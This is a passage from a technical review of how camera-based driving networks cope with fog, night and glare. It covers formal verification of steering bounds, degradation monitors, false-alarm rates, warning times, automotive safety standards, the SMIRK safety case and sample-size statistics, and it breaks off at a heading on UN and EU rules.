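In the "low sun" condition on the urban road, the terrain shaded the whole road rather than leaving it in glare. There was no light from headlamps or street lamps, and the images changed more than they did at night.

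The network issued five steering commands a second, and the verifier examined one position for every eight commands, so the positions were 1.6 seconds, or about 14 m, apart. At each position, Ghalan and colleagues divided the range of s into 16 pieces and used CROWN to bound how far the steering could move from the network's output on the clear image. With only four pieces, the bound for one case was 7 per cent above the tolerance. They then averaged the changes over the lap, so that brief errors in opposite directions cancel and a steady bias remains.

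### How much steering error the lane allows

The tolerance is based on the space between the car and the lane edges. The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car is 2.164 m wide, so a centred car has (3.5 − 2.164) ÷ 2 = 0.668 m on each side.

By the earlier steering formula, with the distance travelled written as v × T, a steady error of δ radians moves a car sideways by about v²T²δ ÷ (2L) in T seconds, where v is its speed and L the distance between its axles. Ghalan and colleagues set the sideways movement equal to the available space and solved for δ, using 8.94 m/s for the speed, 3.005 m between the axles and 1.85 s for T:

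δ = (2 × 3.005 × 0.668) ÷ (8.94² × 1.85²) = 0.0147 radians, or 0.84°

The network expresses steering as a fraction of a 70° maximum, so the tolerance is 0.84 ÷ 70 = 0.0120.

Lane width, car width and speed are known, but T, the time a steering error lasts before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane, is fitted. Ghalan and colleagues chose 1.85 s from the bias at which highway laps began to fail. This guarantees some agreement between proof and driving on the highway, although every highway verdict holds across a range of T whose largest value is 1.7 times its smallest. They kept the same value for the urban road, so that road is a fairer test of whether the proof matches driving.

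### Comparing the verdicts with the driving

Ghalan and colleagues drove three laps for each combination of network and condition, always at the full strength of fog, night or low sun. The table leaves out clear conditions, where the change in steering is zero by definition. The distances are how far the centre of the car strayed from the centre of the lane, and the limit is 0.67 m.

| Road and training | Condition | Driving result | Verdict |
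|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Fog | Stayed in lane, 0.40 m | Certified |
| Highway, clear only | Night | Left lane | Not certified |
| Highway, clear only | Low sun | Left lane | Not certified |
| Highway, all conditions | Fog | Stayed in lane, 0.11 m | Certified |
| Highway, all conditions | Night | Stayed in lane, 0.26 m | Certified |
| Highway, all conditions | Low sun | Stayed in lane, 0.16 m | Certified |
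| Urban, clear only | Fog | Left lane | Not certified |
| Urban, clear only | Night | Left lane | Not certified |
| Urban, clear only | Low sun | Left lane | Not certified |
| Urban, all conditions | Fog | Stayed in lane, 0.59 m | Not certified |
| Urban, all conditions | Night | Stayed in lane, 0.30 m | Not certified |
| Urban, all conditions | Low sun | Stayed in lane, 0.67 m | Certified |

The verdict matches the driving in 10 of the 12 cases, and no certified network left its lane. This is encouraging, but the much simpler assumption that a network can handle only the conditions it trained on is right in 11 cases. The networks trained on all conditions also had to drive safely in each of them before verification began, so their six successes were certain in advance. The most informative highway result is the one case where the simpler assumption is wrong. CROWN certified the clear-trained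 network in fog, which was not in its training data, and the network stayed in its lane.

On the urban road, the car had the least room to spare in low sun, the certified case, where it used essentially all of the 0.67 m available. At night, which had no certificate, it strayed only 0.30 m.

The two safe cases went uncertified partly because the proof allows the strength of the fog or darkness to differ at every position along the road, whereas each lap used one strength throughout. Ghalan and colleagues found combinations of strengths for which the network's own average steering change reached 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night, so a loose bound does not fully explain the result. Fog does vary along real roads, but in the worst combination the strengths make every error push the car the same way, which real weather is unlikely to do for a whole lap.

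These two refusals also depend on the fitted T. The tolerance is inversely proportional to T², so setting T to 1.5 s, roughly a human driver's reaction time, would raise the tolerance from 0.0120 to 0.0183. The same combinations would then reach about 0.8 times the tolerance. However, the refusal in fog fits other evidence that the urban network had little margin. Ghalan and colleagues trained 16 more networks of this kind and drove them under a stricter pass mark, and none passed.

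According to *Testing Between the Test Cases*, ten strengths at each of the 133 urban positions would make 10¹³³ combinations, too many to drive or sample. That number overstates the advantage of the proof, because an average is a sum of separate terms and an engineer can find its worst value by taking the worst strength at each position separately. This requires 1,330 runs of the network on stored images. The proof adds a guarantee for the strengths between the ten tested.

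### Did the proof find failures between the tests?

Ghalan and colleagues also looked for the single strength that caused the largest average bias. In the table, 1 is the whole tolerance.

| Urban network | Bias at full strength | Largest bias at any one strength | Laps at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only, fog | 0.69 | 1.01, at s = 0.41 | Left lane |
| Clear only, low sun | 0.37 | 1.87, at s = 0.60 | Left lane |

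Both biases are within the tolerance at full strength, so a bound calculated only at full strength would have certified a network that cannot keep the vehicle in its lane. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the network failed between the test cases.

The calculation supports the first point but not the second. The failed laps were driven at full strength, so the car was never driven in fog at 0.41 or low sun at 0.60. A large bias at those strengths cannot explain why the car left its lane at full strength, where the calculated bias was small. The laps had also already shown that both networks fail at full strength. None of the 12 cases shows a failure between tested strengths, such as a network that drives safely in clear conditions and in full fog but leaves its lane in thinner fog.

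Something other than the average bias must have caused these failures. The errors may have been large in a few bends and cancelled out over the lap. The car may also have drifted far enough for the camera to record views not among the stored images, in which case the proof did not cover them.

The fog result is also marginal, since reducing T from 1.85 to 1.84 s would bring 1.01 back within the tolerance. The low-sun figure of 1.87 is more likely to reflect a real weakness at intermediate strength. Ghalan and colleagues plan to test this directly by rendering low sun at several intermediate strengths and driving in each.

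### What the certificate leaves out

An average over a lap can hide an error large enough to cause a crash. The 133 urban positions represent about three and a half minutes of driving. If the steering change were five times the tolerance at two neighbouring positions and zero elsewhere, the average would be 8 per cent of the tolerance. Yet, by the formula used to derive the tolerance, an error of that size would carry the car 3.3 m sideways in 1.85 seconds unless the network corrected it.

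Ghalan and colleagues first judged each network by its worst single image, but this rejected networks that drove well. An average over a moving window of about two seconds would match the derivation better. It would need more closely spaced positions, because the present ones are 1.6 seconds apart and the certificate does not cover the road between them.

Because the calculation uses the clear image as its baseline, it gives a change of zero for a network that steers equally badly in clear conditions and in fog. The tolerance also assumes that the car starts in the centre of its lane with 0.668 m to spare. Even in clear conditions, the urban network trained on all four conditions strayed by up to 0.40 m, which left only about 0.27 m where it strayed furthest.

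The blends may not match any real weather either. In the earlier fog example, a pedestrian kept about 40 per cent of their contrast at 30 m and 17 per cent at 60 m. A half-strength blend with the clear image gives about 70 and 58 per cent. Real fog thin enough to leave 70 per cent at 30 m would leave only 49 per cent at 60 m, so the blend makes distant objects too clear. A half-strength blend of day and night combines faded daylight shadows with faint headlamp beams, like a double exposure. The bound holds for these images, but a developer would still need to check that the network responds to them as it does to real dusk or thin fog.

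### Whole drives and larger networks

A bound computed on stored images does not account for how a car's drift changes what its camera records next. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, include that feedback in the proof. They train a small image generator whose inputs are the vehicle's state and a few physical quantities, such as the lighting, each with a fixed range. From a set of possible states, the software bounds the images the camera could record, then the commands the network could give, then the states the vehicle could reach, and repeats this for the next step.

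On a greyscale version of an emergency braking problem, an earlier verifier had left 38 per cent of the starting states undecided, and the new procedure decided all of them. On a colour version, which nobody had verified before, it decided more than 80 per cent. Decided regions include those in which the procedure found a failure, so a decided region is not necessarily safe. The guarantee applies to a real car only to the extent that the generator's images resemble what the car's camera would record.

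Network size is a harder obstacle. The largest network that Ghalan and colleagues verified has about 102,000 hidden units and produces one steering value, whereas current driving models can have billions of parameters and plan a whole path. They also found that the bounds were 2.3 to 3.7 times looser for a deeper network than for a wider one of the same size, which is a problem for modern encoders because they are deep.

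The 2025 contest gives an idea of what verification tools can attempt. It included a network with 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks involved changing only one pixel. One benchmark used two vision transformers, the type of network used in encoders such as DINOv3, but these had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. They classified about 60 per cent of small, unaltered images correctly.

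Those two transformers also use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. Layer normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on the image, and Akinwande and colleagues note that verifiers can bound such a division only loosely. The same division lets a network adapt partly to changes in brightness, so layer normalisation may help a car at night but makes limits on its behaviour harder to prove.

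## Testing whether the vehicle knows it cannot see

A car on the road cannot determine whether the fog ahead falls within the set of images that a certified bound covers, so it also needs degradation detection, which can itself fail. In the Tesla investigation, NHTSA is examining whether FSD detects reduced visibility and alerts the driver "with sufficient time to respond". To check this before release, a developer has to measure how many real problems the detector catches, how often it raises a false alarm and how early it warns.

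The test needs a definition of "degraded" perception. A useful one is that perception is degraded when the distance at which the car can detect a pedestrian is shorter than the distance it needs to stop. Under this definition, the same fog may degrade perception at 90 km/h but not at 30 km/h. Darkness alone is a poor definition, because a car designed for night driving should not raise an alarm every evening.

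### What a monitor can measure

The most direct monitors check the camera image for low contrast, blur or blocked areas. *VALISENS* (2025) describes a multi-sensor driving system with a monitor for bad weather, dirt, ice and camera defects. As the camera's condition worsened, an object detector's accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.54 and then to 0.28. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) combines twelve kinds of degradation into one health score. For seven of them, including fog, the score gave a warning before an object detector reached a preset failure level. Glare never brought the detector to that level, so the test could not show whether the score gives early warning of glare.

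A second sensor offers another check. If lidar detects a solid shape at 40 m and the camera network detects nothing there, at least one of them is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that disagreement does not always show which one, and suggests also checking each sensor against predictions from earlier moments. Both sensors can also miss the same pedestrian in dense fog, so their agreement does not prove that the road is empty.

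Monitors can also estimate the uncertainty of the network's output. One method is to train several copies of the network, called an ensemble, from different random starting weights and compare their outputs. Suppose five copies steer 0.8°, 0.9°, 1.0°, 1.1° and 1.2° in daylight, but −2°, −1°, 0°, 3° and 5° at night. The average is 1° both times, but the standard deviation rises from 0.14° to 2.6°. Monte Carlo dropout is a similar method that runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. Neither method helps if all the versions make the same mistake.

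The last group of monitors measures how far the current input lies from the training data. An autoencoder compresses an image and rebuilds it, and the rebuilding error is usually larger for unfamiliar images. The Mahalanobis distance D applies the same idea to representations:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here, z is the current representation, μ is the training average, and Σ describes how the numbers vary together. If they vary independently, D² is the sum of their squared distances from the average, each measured in standard deviations.

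In the earlier two-number example, suppose the training average is (0.75, 0.40) and the standard deviations are 0.25 and 0.15.

| Image | Representation | Mahalanobis distance | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear light | (0.90, 0.55) | 1.17 | Brake |
| Dusk | (0.10, 0.55) | 2.79 | Brake |
| Light haze | (0.90, 0.48) | 0.80 | Continue |

A monitor with a threshold of 2 would raise an alarm at dusk, although the car still brakes, but not in the haze, where the car does not brake. The haze image scores as more ordinary than the clear one.

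### Unfamiliar images and bad plans

In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) found a similar mismatch in a real planner, VAD. They tried to predict its failures on 5,119 recorded nuScenes frames. A plan failed if it was more than 2 m from the human driver's path on average, or if it hit something that the human's path avoided. They measured each monitor by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

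| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity of the camera features | 0.50 |
| Unfamiliarity of the overhead-view features | 0.53 |
| Planner's representation, with training on known failures | 0.84 |
| Vehicle state, route command and planned path, with the same training | 0.90 |
| Both of the above together | 0.89 |

Unfamiliarity barely helped to predict failure, and the monitor that did best had no access to the network's internal numbers. Part of its advantage comes from the definition of failure, which depends on the planned path. When failure was defined as passing within 1 m of another road user, a monitor using either the network's representation or external information reached an AUROC of only about 0.70.

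This was not a lighting test, so it does not show that speed and planned path would reveal a blinded camera. Unfamiliarity was more useful on a second task, drawing lane maps, where its AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. A developer would have to check how useful unfamiliarity is separately for each network and type of failure.

### Predicting failures in a simulator

SelfOracle, an early failure predictor for driving networks, uses an autoencoder. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019) trained the autoencoder on sunny simulated drives, fitted a statistical distribution to its reconstruction errors, and set a threshold that about 5 per cent of normal errors should exceed.

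Three steering networks then drove through day–night cycles, rain, snow and fog. SelfOracle had to raise an alarm more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road, and did so for 405 of 526 failures (77 per cent). Its false-alarm rate was 4.6 per cent in normal conditions and 11.9 per cent in altered ones. The paper's introduction reports a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent alongside the 77 per cent, but its results do not support that combination. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms in normal conditions to 0.2 per cent but caught only 56 per cent of failures.

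SelfOracle's performance declined only slightly when it had to warn six seconds ahead. Stocco and colleagues caution that the tracks contained unusual conditions almost everywhere, so the alarms may have been responses to bad weather in general rather than to an approaching failure.

A system with a good AUROC could still miss most failures. A version that predicted each image from earlier ones had an AUROC of 0.915, close to the autoencoder's 0.924, but its threshold was so high that it caught only 10 per cent of failures.

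*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared SelfOracle with newer methods in the same simulator. The severe conditions included night, and the milder ones were rain, fog and snow without large changes in brightness.

| Monitor | Severe: failures caught 1 s and 3 s ahead | Milder: failures caught 1 s and 3 s ahead |
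|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten networks | 100%, 100% | 100%, 79% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 93%, 96% | 100%, 63% |
| SelfOracle | 100%, 89% | 98%, 62% |

Milder conditions were harder to detect early. The ensemble's precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 89 per cent for the milder set at three seconds and 43 per cent for the severe set. These figures are uncertain because each set had one sunny simulation for setting thresholds and counting false alarms. The ensemble took less than 5 milliseconds per image, but its networks were tiny by current standards, and running ten copies of a modern planner would take much more computation.

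### Recent results for night, fog and glare

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested whether general-purpose encoders could flag changed conditions. They modelled the distribution of each encoder's representations of clear street images, then flagged images that were unlikely under that model. The table shows the share of changed images the monitor caught when it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of normal ones. The night, fog and rain images are real, and the lens flare is artificial.

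| Encoder | Night | Fog | Lens flare | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 98% | 92% | 95% | 65% |
| CLIP | 77% | 96% | 53% | 78% |
| DINO | 73% | 65% | 67% | 42% |
| DINOv2 | 61% | 41% | 20% | 33% |

Grounding DINO, a model trained to find objects from text descriptions, worked best overall. However, a monitor that detects night does not necessarily detect perception failures, and a clock could provide much of the same information. The Grounding DINO monitor, trained on images of German streets, also flagged essentially every image from an Indian driving dataset, so it could not distinguish bad light from an unfamiliar country.

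Keser and colleagues did find a link between unfamiliarity and errors. On the Indian images, rejecting the least familiar three-quarters raised a segmentation network's overlap score from 43.6 to 49.4 per cent. The gain is modest for a monitor that would leave the car without usable camera input most of the time. The tests used single images, so they do not show how early the monitor would give a warning.

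The alarm based on changed explanations, which Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested on Alpamayo R1, worked less well in thicker fog. It caught 77 per cent of large plan changes in light fog, with 4 per cent false alarms, but 60 per cent in heavy fog, with 10 per cent false alarms. In brightened images it caught 73 per cent, also with 10 per cent false alarms. Like representation drift, the alarm needs a clean copy of each image for comparison. Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose comparing successive explanations instead, but have not yet tested this. The model also took 8 to 15 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel 110 to 210 m.

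These studies measure whether a monitor can predict trouble. None of them let an alarm change how the car drove, so they don't show whether the warning and response together would prevent a crash.

### Why most alarms may be false

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if degradation is rare. In an illustrative example, perception is degraded in 1 per cent of driving minutes. The monitor catches 95 per cent of those minutes and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of the others. Over 1,000 minutes:

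- Correct alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alarms: 990 × 0.02 = 19.8
- Share of alarms that are correct: 9.5 ÷ 29.3 = 32 per cent

The driver would get a false alarm about every 50 minutes and might soon start to ignore the alarms. In a foggy region where perception is degraded in 20 per cent of minutes, 92 per cent of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

In altered conditions, only 28 per cent of SelfOracle's alarms preceded a failure, although failures followed about 6 per cent of the periods tested. With a much better driving system, failures might follow only one period in 1,000. A monitor with the same 77 per cent detection rate and 4.6 per cent false-alarm rate would then be right in less than 2 per cent of its alarms.

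A false-alarm rate also means little without its unit. At ten images a second, a rate of 2 per cent per image would produce about 12 false alarms a minute. Requiring several suspicious images in a row would remove many of them but would also delay real warnings.

### Warning time and the possible responses

Suppose a car is travelling at 90 km/h (25 m/s) towards a fog bank on a wet road. In the fog, it can detect a stationary vehicle from 30 m away. With a half-second delay and braking at 5 m/s², it can stop within that distance only if it enters the fog at 54 km/h (15 m/s) or less. At 54 km/h, it travels 7.5 m during the delay and 22.5 m while braking.

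Slowing to that speed at a gentle 2 m/s² takes five seconds. If the monitor warns only two seconds before the fog, the car enters at 76 km/h and could hit the vehicle at about 56 km/h. Braking at 5 m/s² would reach the safe speed in two seconds, but two in three alarms are false, and braking that hard each time would endanger the traffic behind. A monitor that warns earlier may therefore prevent more harm than a more accurate one that warns later.

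The table compares the main responses in this example. The five seconds for a handover is an assumption, and some people would need longer.

| Response | Time and distance from 90 km/h | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Slow gently to 54 km/h | 5 s, 100 m | Useful only if detection still works at short range |
| Rely on other sensors | Almost immediate | The same conditions may impair them |
| Stop gently | 12.5 s, 156 m | A stationary car in fog may be hit from behind |
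| Hand over to a person | 5 s, 125 m | The person may see no better, and a driverless car has no driver |

Slowing down is often the best first response because it does little harm if the alarm is false. A developer could set a low threshold for slowing and a higher one for stopping. A dirty camera may also need cleaning, so the monitor should identify the cause where possible. Possenti and colleagues provide a toolkit for injecting sensor faults, which could help test this.

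To help a car switch to other sensors, *RAF* (2026) trains a fusion network to identify and suppress the parts of an image that weather has spoiled. But lidar alone may not be enough. In bad-weather tests of vehicles that share sensor data, *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* reports detection scores of 20 to 38 for lidar-only systems and 56 to 65 for systems that combined lidar with radar.

The time available also depends on how quickly conditions change. Fog often thickens gradually, but a car leaving a tunnel can face low sun almost at once. A camera monitor cannot give five seconds' warning of glare that has not yet reached the lens. The car would have to predict the glare from the time of day, a map or warnings from other vehicles, and slow down in advance.

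### When a steady encoder hides the darkness

An encoder that discards information about lighting can keep the driving plan steady, but it may also remove the signal that conditions have worsened. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when the representation of the current image is more than 1.0 from the nearest training example. A change in lighting cannot change this distance by more than it moves the representation. If a clear image is 0.6 away and darkness moves its representation by 0.3, the night image is at most 0.9 away and cannot trigger the alarm.

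That does no harm while the pedestrian remains detectable. But if darkness hides the pedestrian completely, the encoder may produce the representation of a clear, empty road. Nothing in that representation would cause the planner to slow down, or cause a monitor that used only the representation to raise an alarm.

No study appears to have varied a driving encoder's sensitivity to light and measured the effect on both the plans and the monitor, so for driving this remains an inference. Research on general images gives it some support. *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (2023) uses representations designed to stop a detector from flagging changes in style alone. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a study of 56 image classifiers, found that advanced training methods could weaken the detection of unfamiliar images.

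The closest driving evidence is DINOv2's weak performance in the tests by Keser and colleagues. Planners using its successor, DINOv3, performed consistently in the restyled scenes of the navdream benchmark. But DINOv2's training data included the street datasets used in the monitoring test, and the two encoders differ in many other ways. DINOv2's representations may also contain a clear lighting signal that the monitor failed to use. A linear probe trained to distinguish day from night could be used to check this.

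A developer might avoid the conflict by giving the monitor information that the planner does not use to locate objects. The monitor could read the original image and the camera's exposure settings, or an earlier layer of the encoder. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) shows that adding numbers to a representation can make it more sensitive to colour changes while leaving a classifier's predictions exactly the same. In a car, such numbers could influence speed without changing a pedestrian's estimated position. The developer would still have to calibrate them against detection distance, because measuring darkness does not show how well the encoder works in the dark.

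Researchers could test this directly because Wang and colleagues have already built planners with frozen and fine-tuned versions of the same encoder. They could darken the same scenes in small steps and record the light level at which each plan becomes unsafe and the level at which a monitor reading each encoder's representation raises an alarm. The tension would be real if the frozen encoder kept the plan safe in darker scenes than the fine-tuned one did, but its monitor raised the alarm only after the plan had become unsafe.

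## From test results to a safety case

Measuring when a car's plans become unsafe in the dark is only part of judging whether it is ready for the road. Someone also has to decide how often the car may fail, and how much evidence would show that it fails no more often than that. Engineers set out this reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument has to begin by stating the conditions it covers, because tests on dry summer nights support a claim only about such nights.

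### Describing light and weather

A developer states those conditions in the operational design domain (ODD). ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), usually called ISO 34503, provides a common vocabulary for them. The vocabulary has three main branches: scenery, such as road types and junctions; moving elements, including traffic and the car itself; and environmental conditions, with separate clauses for weather, airborne particles and illumination.

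The developer has to give an objective measure for each condition. In one of the standard's examples, a system can handle only light rain, so its ODD has to state the limit of 2.5 mm per hour. Conditions may also depend on each other. Another example allows 70 km/h without rain and 40 km/h with it. A hypothetical entry for light could follow the same pattern:

- Night without street lamps, dry road, clear air: up to 65 km/h
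- Night without street lamps, light rain: up to 40 km/h
- Sun less than 10° above the horizon and within 20° of the direction of travel: not permitted

This detail matters because a developer who includes a broad condition in an ODD also includes everything the standard lists under it. A developer who listed illumination without restrictions would therefore be claiming that the car can drive in every kind of light the standard lists.

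ISO 34503 separates the ODD from the target operational domain, the real conditions in which people will use the car. A car whose ODD excludes low sun will still meet it when the road turns west in the evening. The car therefore has to compare current conditions with its ODD and anticipate reaching the boundary early enough to slow down, hand over control or stop. Tests should cover driving inside the ODD, crossing its boundary, and attempts to start the system outside it. The standard does not set out basic test procedures or detailed monitoring requirements, so two developers could describe night-time conditions identically but test them very differently.

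### What the safety standards require

The established automotive safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a processor that stops working. A network can miss a pedestrian in a dark coat without malfunctioning. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the SOTIF process as a loop. Engineers identify a hazard and the conditions that trigger it, such as low sun. If the risk is too high, they change the function, for example by lowering the permitted speed, and start again. They then test the known hazardous scenarios and search for others. They can stop when the remaining risk, including the estimated risk from undiscovered scenarios, is acceptably small.

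ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI components in road vehicles. It requires developers to derive the network's requirements from the vehicle's safety requirements, justify their data, and support the result with an argument. UL 4600 covers the autonomous product as a whole and requires a safety case that addresses many specified topics. Ghalan and colleagues argue that these standards assume engineers can list the ways a system might fail, which is hardest to do for the best-performing end-to-end policies.

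None of ISO 34503, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 appears to set a numerical threshold for robustness to light, such as a maximum miss rate at a given brightness. The developer chooses the figure and justifies it. This is reasonable because a suitable figure depends on the car's speed, its headlamps and how often it encounters pedestrians. But a buyer cannot tell from a claim of compliance how far away the car can detect a pedestrian at night.

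### Building one claim

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. Borg and colleagues published its code and data, along with a complete safety case for its camera-based pedestrian recognition. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that divides the argument into six stages: scope, safety requirements for the network, data, training, verification and deployment. Even this small system needed 34 items of documentation and evidence.

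SMIRK brakes when radar detects an object that the car would reach within four seconds and a neural network identifies it as a pedestrian in the camera image. The ODD is a rural road in clear daylight, with the sun overhead, the headlights off, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The safety case therefore provides no evidence about darkness, glare or rain. A developer could still apply its steps to a different claim, such as the hypothetical claim that a car travelling at up to 65 km/h on dry, unlit roads in clear air stops before it hits a pedestrian in its path.

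The argument starts with the hazards. Borg and colleagues identified two: missing a pedestrian and braking for something that is not one. They judged missing a pedestrian more severe, but noted that the driver can still brake. A driver can do almost nothing about sudden, unnecessary braking. In a driverless car, nobody can correct either error, so the same miss rate would carry more risk.

The developer next turns the hazard into a measurable requirement. At 65 km/h the car needs about 32 m to stop, assuming the half-second delay and braking rate used earlier. If the developer requires stable detection at 40 m, the spare 8 m allows for an interruption in detection of about 0.4 seconds. Borg and colleagues set requirements for single images and short sequences, such as missing no more than 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 m. They adapted most of the figures from earlier research on pedestrian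 detection, so the limits are not based on an acceptable rate of injury.

The data then has to cover the conditions in the claim. SMIRK's data includes 4,928 simulated pedestrian scenarios, made by moving eight human figures at different speeds, angles and distances. Borg and colleagues reserved three figures (a woman in business clothes, a child and a road worker) for the final test, so the network could not pass by recognising figures from its training. A developer working on unlit roads would also have to vary clothing, headlamp beams, oncoming traffic and the side from which the person appears.

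Engineers from a partner company who had not helped build the network ran this component test on 208,884 images. They tested the detector alone and then with a monitor that rejects unfamiliar objects.

| Measure | Specified limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
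| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections. The monitor brought them well below the limit, but it also rejected real pedestrians, which increased misses almost eighteenfold.

With the monitor, SMIRK also fails the requirement for sequences as Borg and colleagues first specified it. They wrote that 99 per cent of sequences should have no more than one miss, so at most 1 per cent could have more. When they reported the results, they compared the measured 2.3 per cent with a limit of 3 per cent and counted it as a pass.

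Most of the misses added by the monitor involved one figure, which the average miss rate obscures. In the published counts, 2,546 of the 2,762 added misses involved the road worker, the male figure in the test set. All of the added misses were within 50 m. If the worker appeared in about a third of the close images, the miss rate for that figure was nearly 9 per cent, above the limit of 7 per cent. Borg and colleagues examined the child separately as the most troublesome case, but not the worker. A plausible cause is that no figure in the training data wore work clothes, so the monitor treated such clothes as unfamiliar. The developer should set a limit for each kind of clothing on unlit roads, where two of the three cars in the IIHS clothing test often hit a dummy with reflective strips.

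Closed-loop tests show whether the car stops after detecting a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues chose 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations, so that every pair of settings occurred at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25, including four with the road worker, but the car still hit two pedestrians. One of them ran towards the car from 20 m away. SMIRK detected this pedestrian, but the car had too little distance to stop and had barely slowed from 16 m/s when it hit them.

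Testing every pair of conditions can also miss a failure that requires three together. A car might detect a pedestrian in a dark coat when using its low beams, and detect the same pedestrian beside oncoming headlamps when using its high beams, but miss the pedestrian beside oncoming headlamps when using its low beams. The developer would need to add such combinations deliberately and repeat some of them on a track in real darkness.

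SMIRK's monitor would be of little use for the unlit-road claim because it examines only the area around a detected pedestrian. If the detector misses someone in the dark, the monitor has nothing to examine. An early version examined the whole image and showed promise in detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but it could not reliably reject the cones and other simple shapes in the tests, so Borg and colleagues limited the area it examines. The unlit-road claim needs a monitor that detects when fog, dirt or a failed headlamp has degraded perception.

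### How many night encounters are enough?

What remains after these steps is the residual risk. Suppose a car meets n pedestrians on unlit roads and has the same probability p of missing each one, independently of the others. The chance that it misses none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

With no misses in 3,000 encounters, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 0.1 per cent. If 5 per cent of all encounters happen at night, the developer has to log 60,000 to obtain 3,000 at night. If only a fifth of the night encounters are on unlit roads, the developer has to log 300,000 to obtain 3,000 of these.

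A single miss among the 3,000 would raise the upper limit to 0.16 per cent. The developer would then need about 4,740 night encounters, or 95,000 encounters in total, to return the limit to 0.1 per cent. The limit is much higher for small groups. If only 60 of the 3,000 pedestrians wore reflective strips, detecting all 60 would still leave an upper limit of almost 5 per cent for that group.

Whether 0.1 per cent is low enough depends on exposure. If a fleet had 20,000 encounters a year in which the pedestrian would be hit unless the car braked, that limit would allow up to 20 misses. The developer would have to estimate how many would cause injury and justify accepting that number.

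Counting deaths would take far longer. Ghalan and colleagues cite a calculation that, for a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million km, a developer would have to drive about 6.62 billion test kilometres to demonstrate a lower rate at 5 per cent significance. By the formula above, about 2 billion km without a fatal accident would be enough, so the larger figure presumably allows for some accidents during the test. Encounters accumulate much faster, but a developer who counts them has to show how a missed detection relates to harm.

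These calculations require independent encounters, and neighbouring video frames are not independent. A pedestrian in view for three seconds at 30 frames per second appears in 90 frames with nearly the same coat, background and light. If the network misses the person in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next. A standard correction for such groups is

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

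where n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per encounter, and ρ is the correlation between frames of the same encounter. With 3,000 frames, 90 per encounter and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 66. A perfect record would then give an upper limit of about 4.4 per cent, not 0.1 per cent.

The same problem affects SMIRK's final test, in which about 203,000 pedestrian images came from 1,848 scenarios and only three human figures. The images give a lot of information about distance and angle, but very little about how the system would perform with a fourth person. Neighbouring frames can also make a test too easy if some go into the training set and others into the test set. For this reason, Borg and colleagues kept all frames from a sequence together when they divided their development data.

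Separate encounters can also be related. A thousand crossings at one bus stop share the same background and lamps, and all recordings from one car share the same headlamp alignment. A developer should therefore count the places, nights, cars and people in the sample as well as the encounters.

### When an update voids the evidence

Once a software update changes the network, the 3,000 encounters are evidence only about the old version. A small change can worsen performance in bad light even if ordinary results improve. For example, fine-tuning the DINOv3 encoder slightly improved a planner's standard NAVSIM score but made the planner less robust to restyled scenes.

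After an update, the developer can run the old recordings through the new network. This provides new evidence about detection as long as engineers did not use the same recordings to design the update. If they studied the network's failures on those recordings and retrained it until the failures disappeared, a perfect score would show only that they had fixed those failures. The recordings are less informative about braking and steering than about detection, because the new software might have put the car in a different position. If the camera or headlamps have changed, the recorded images may also no longer match what the car would record.

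A large fleet that logs 10,000 pedestrian encounters a day could collect another 60,000 in six days, while a test fleet that logs 100 a day would need 600 days. Developers can reuse more evidence if they can show that an update doesn't change part of the system, such as a separate braking function with its own network. This is harder to show in end-to-end driving, where training can change the encoder and planner together.

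### The UN and EU rules

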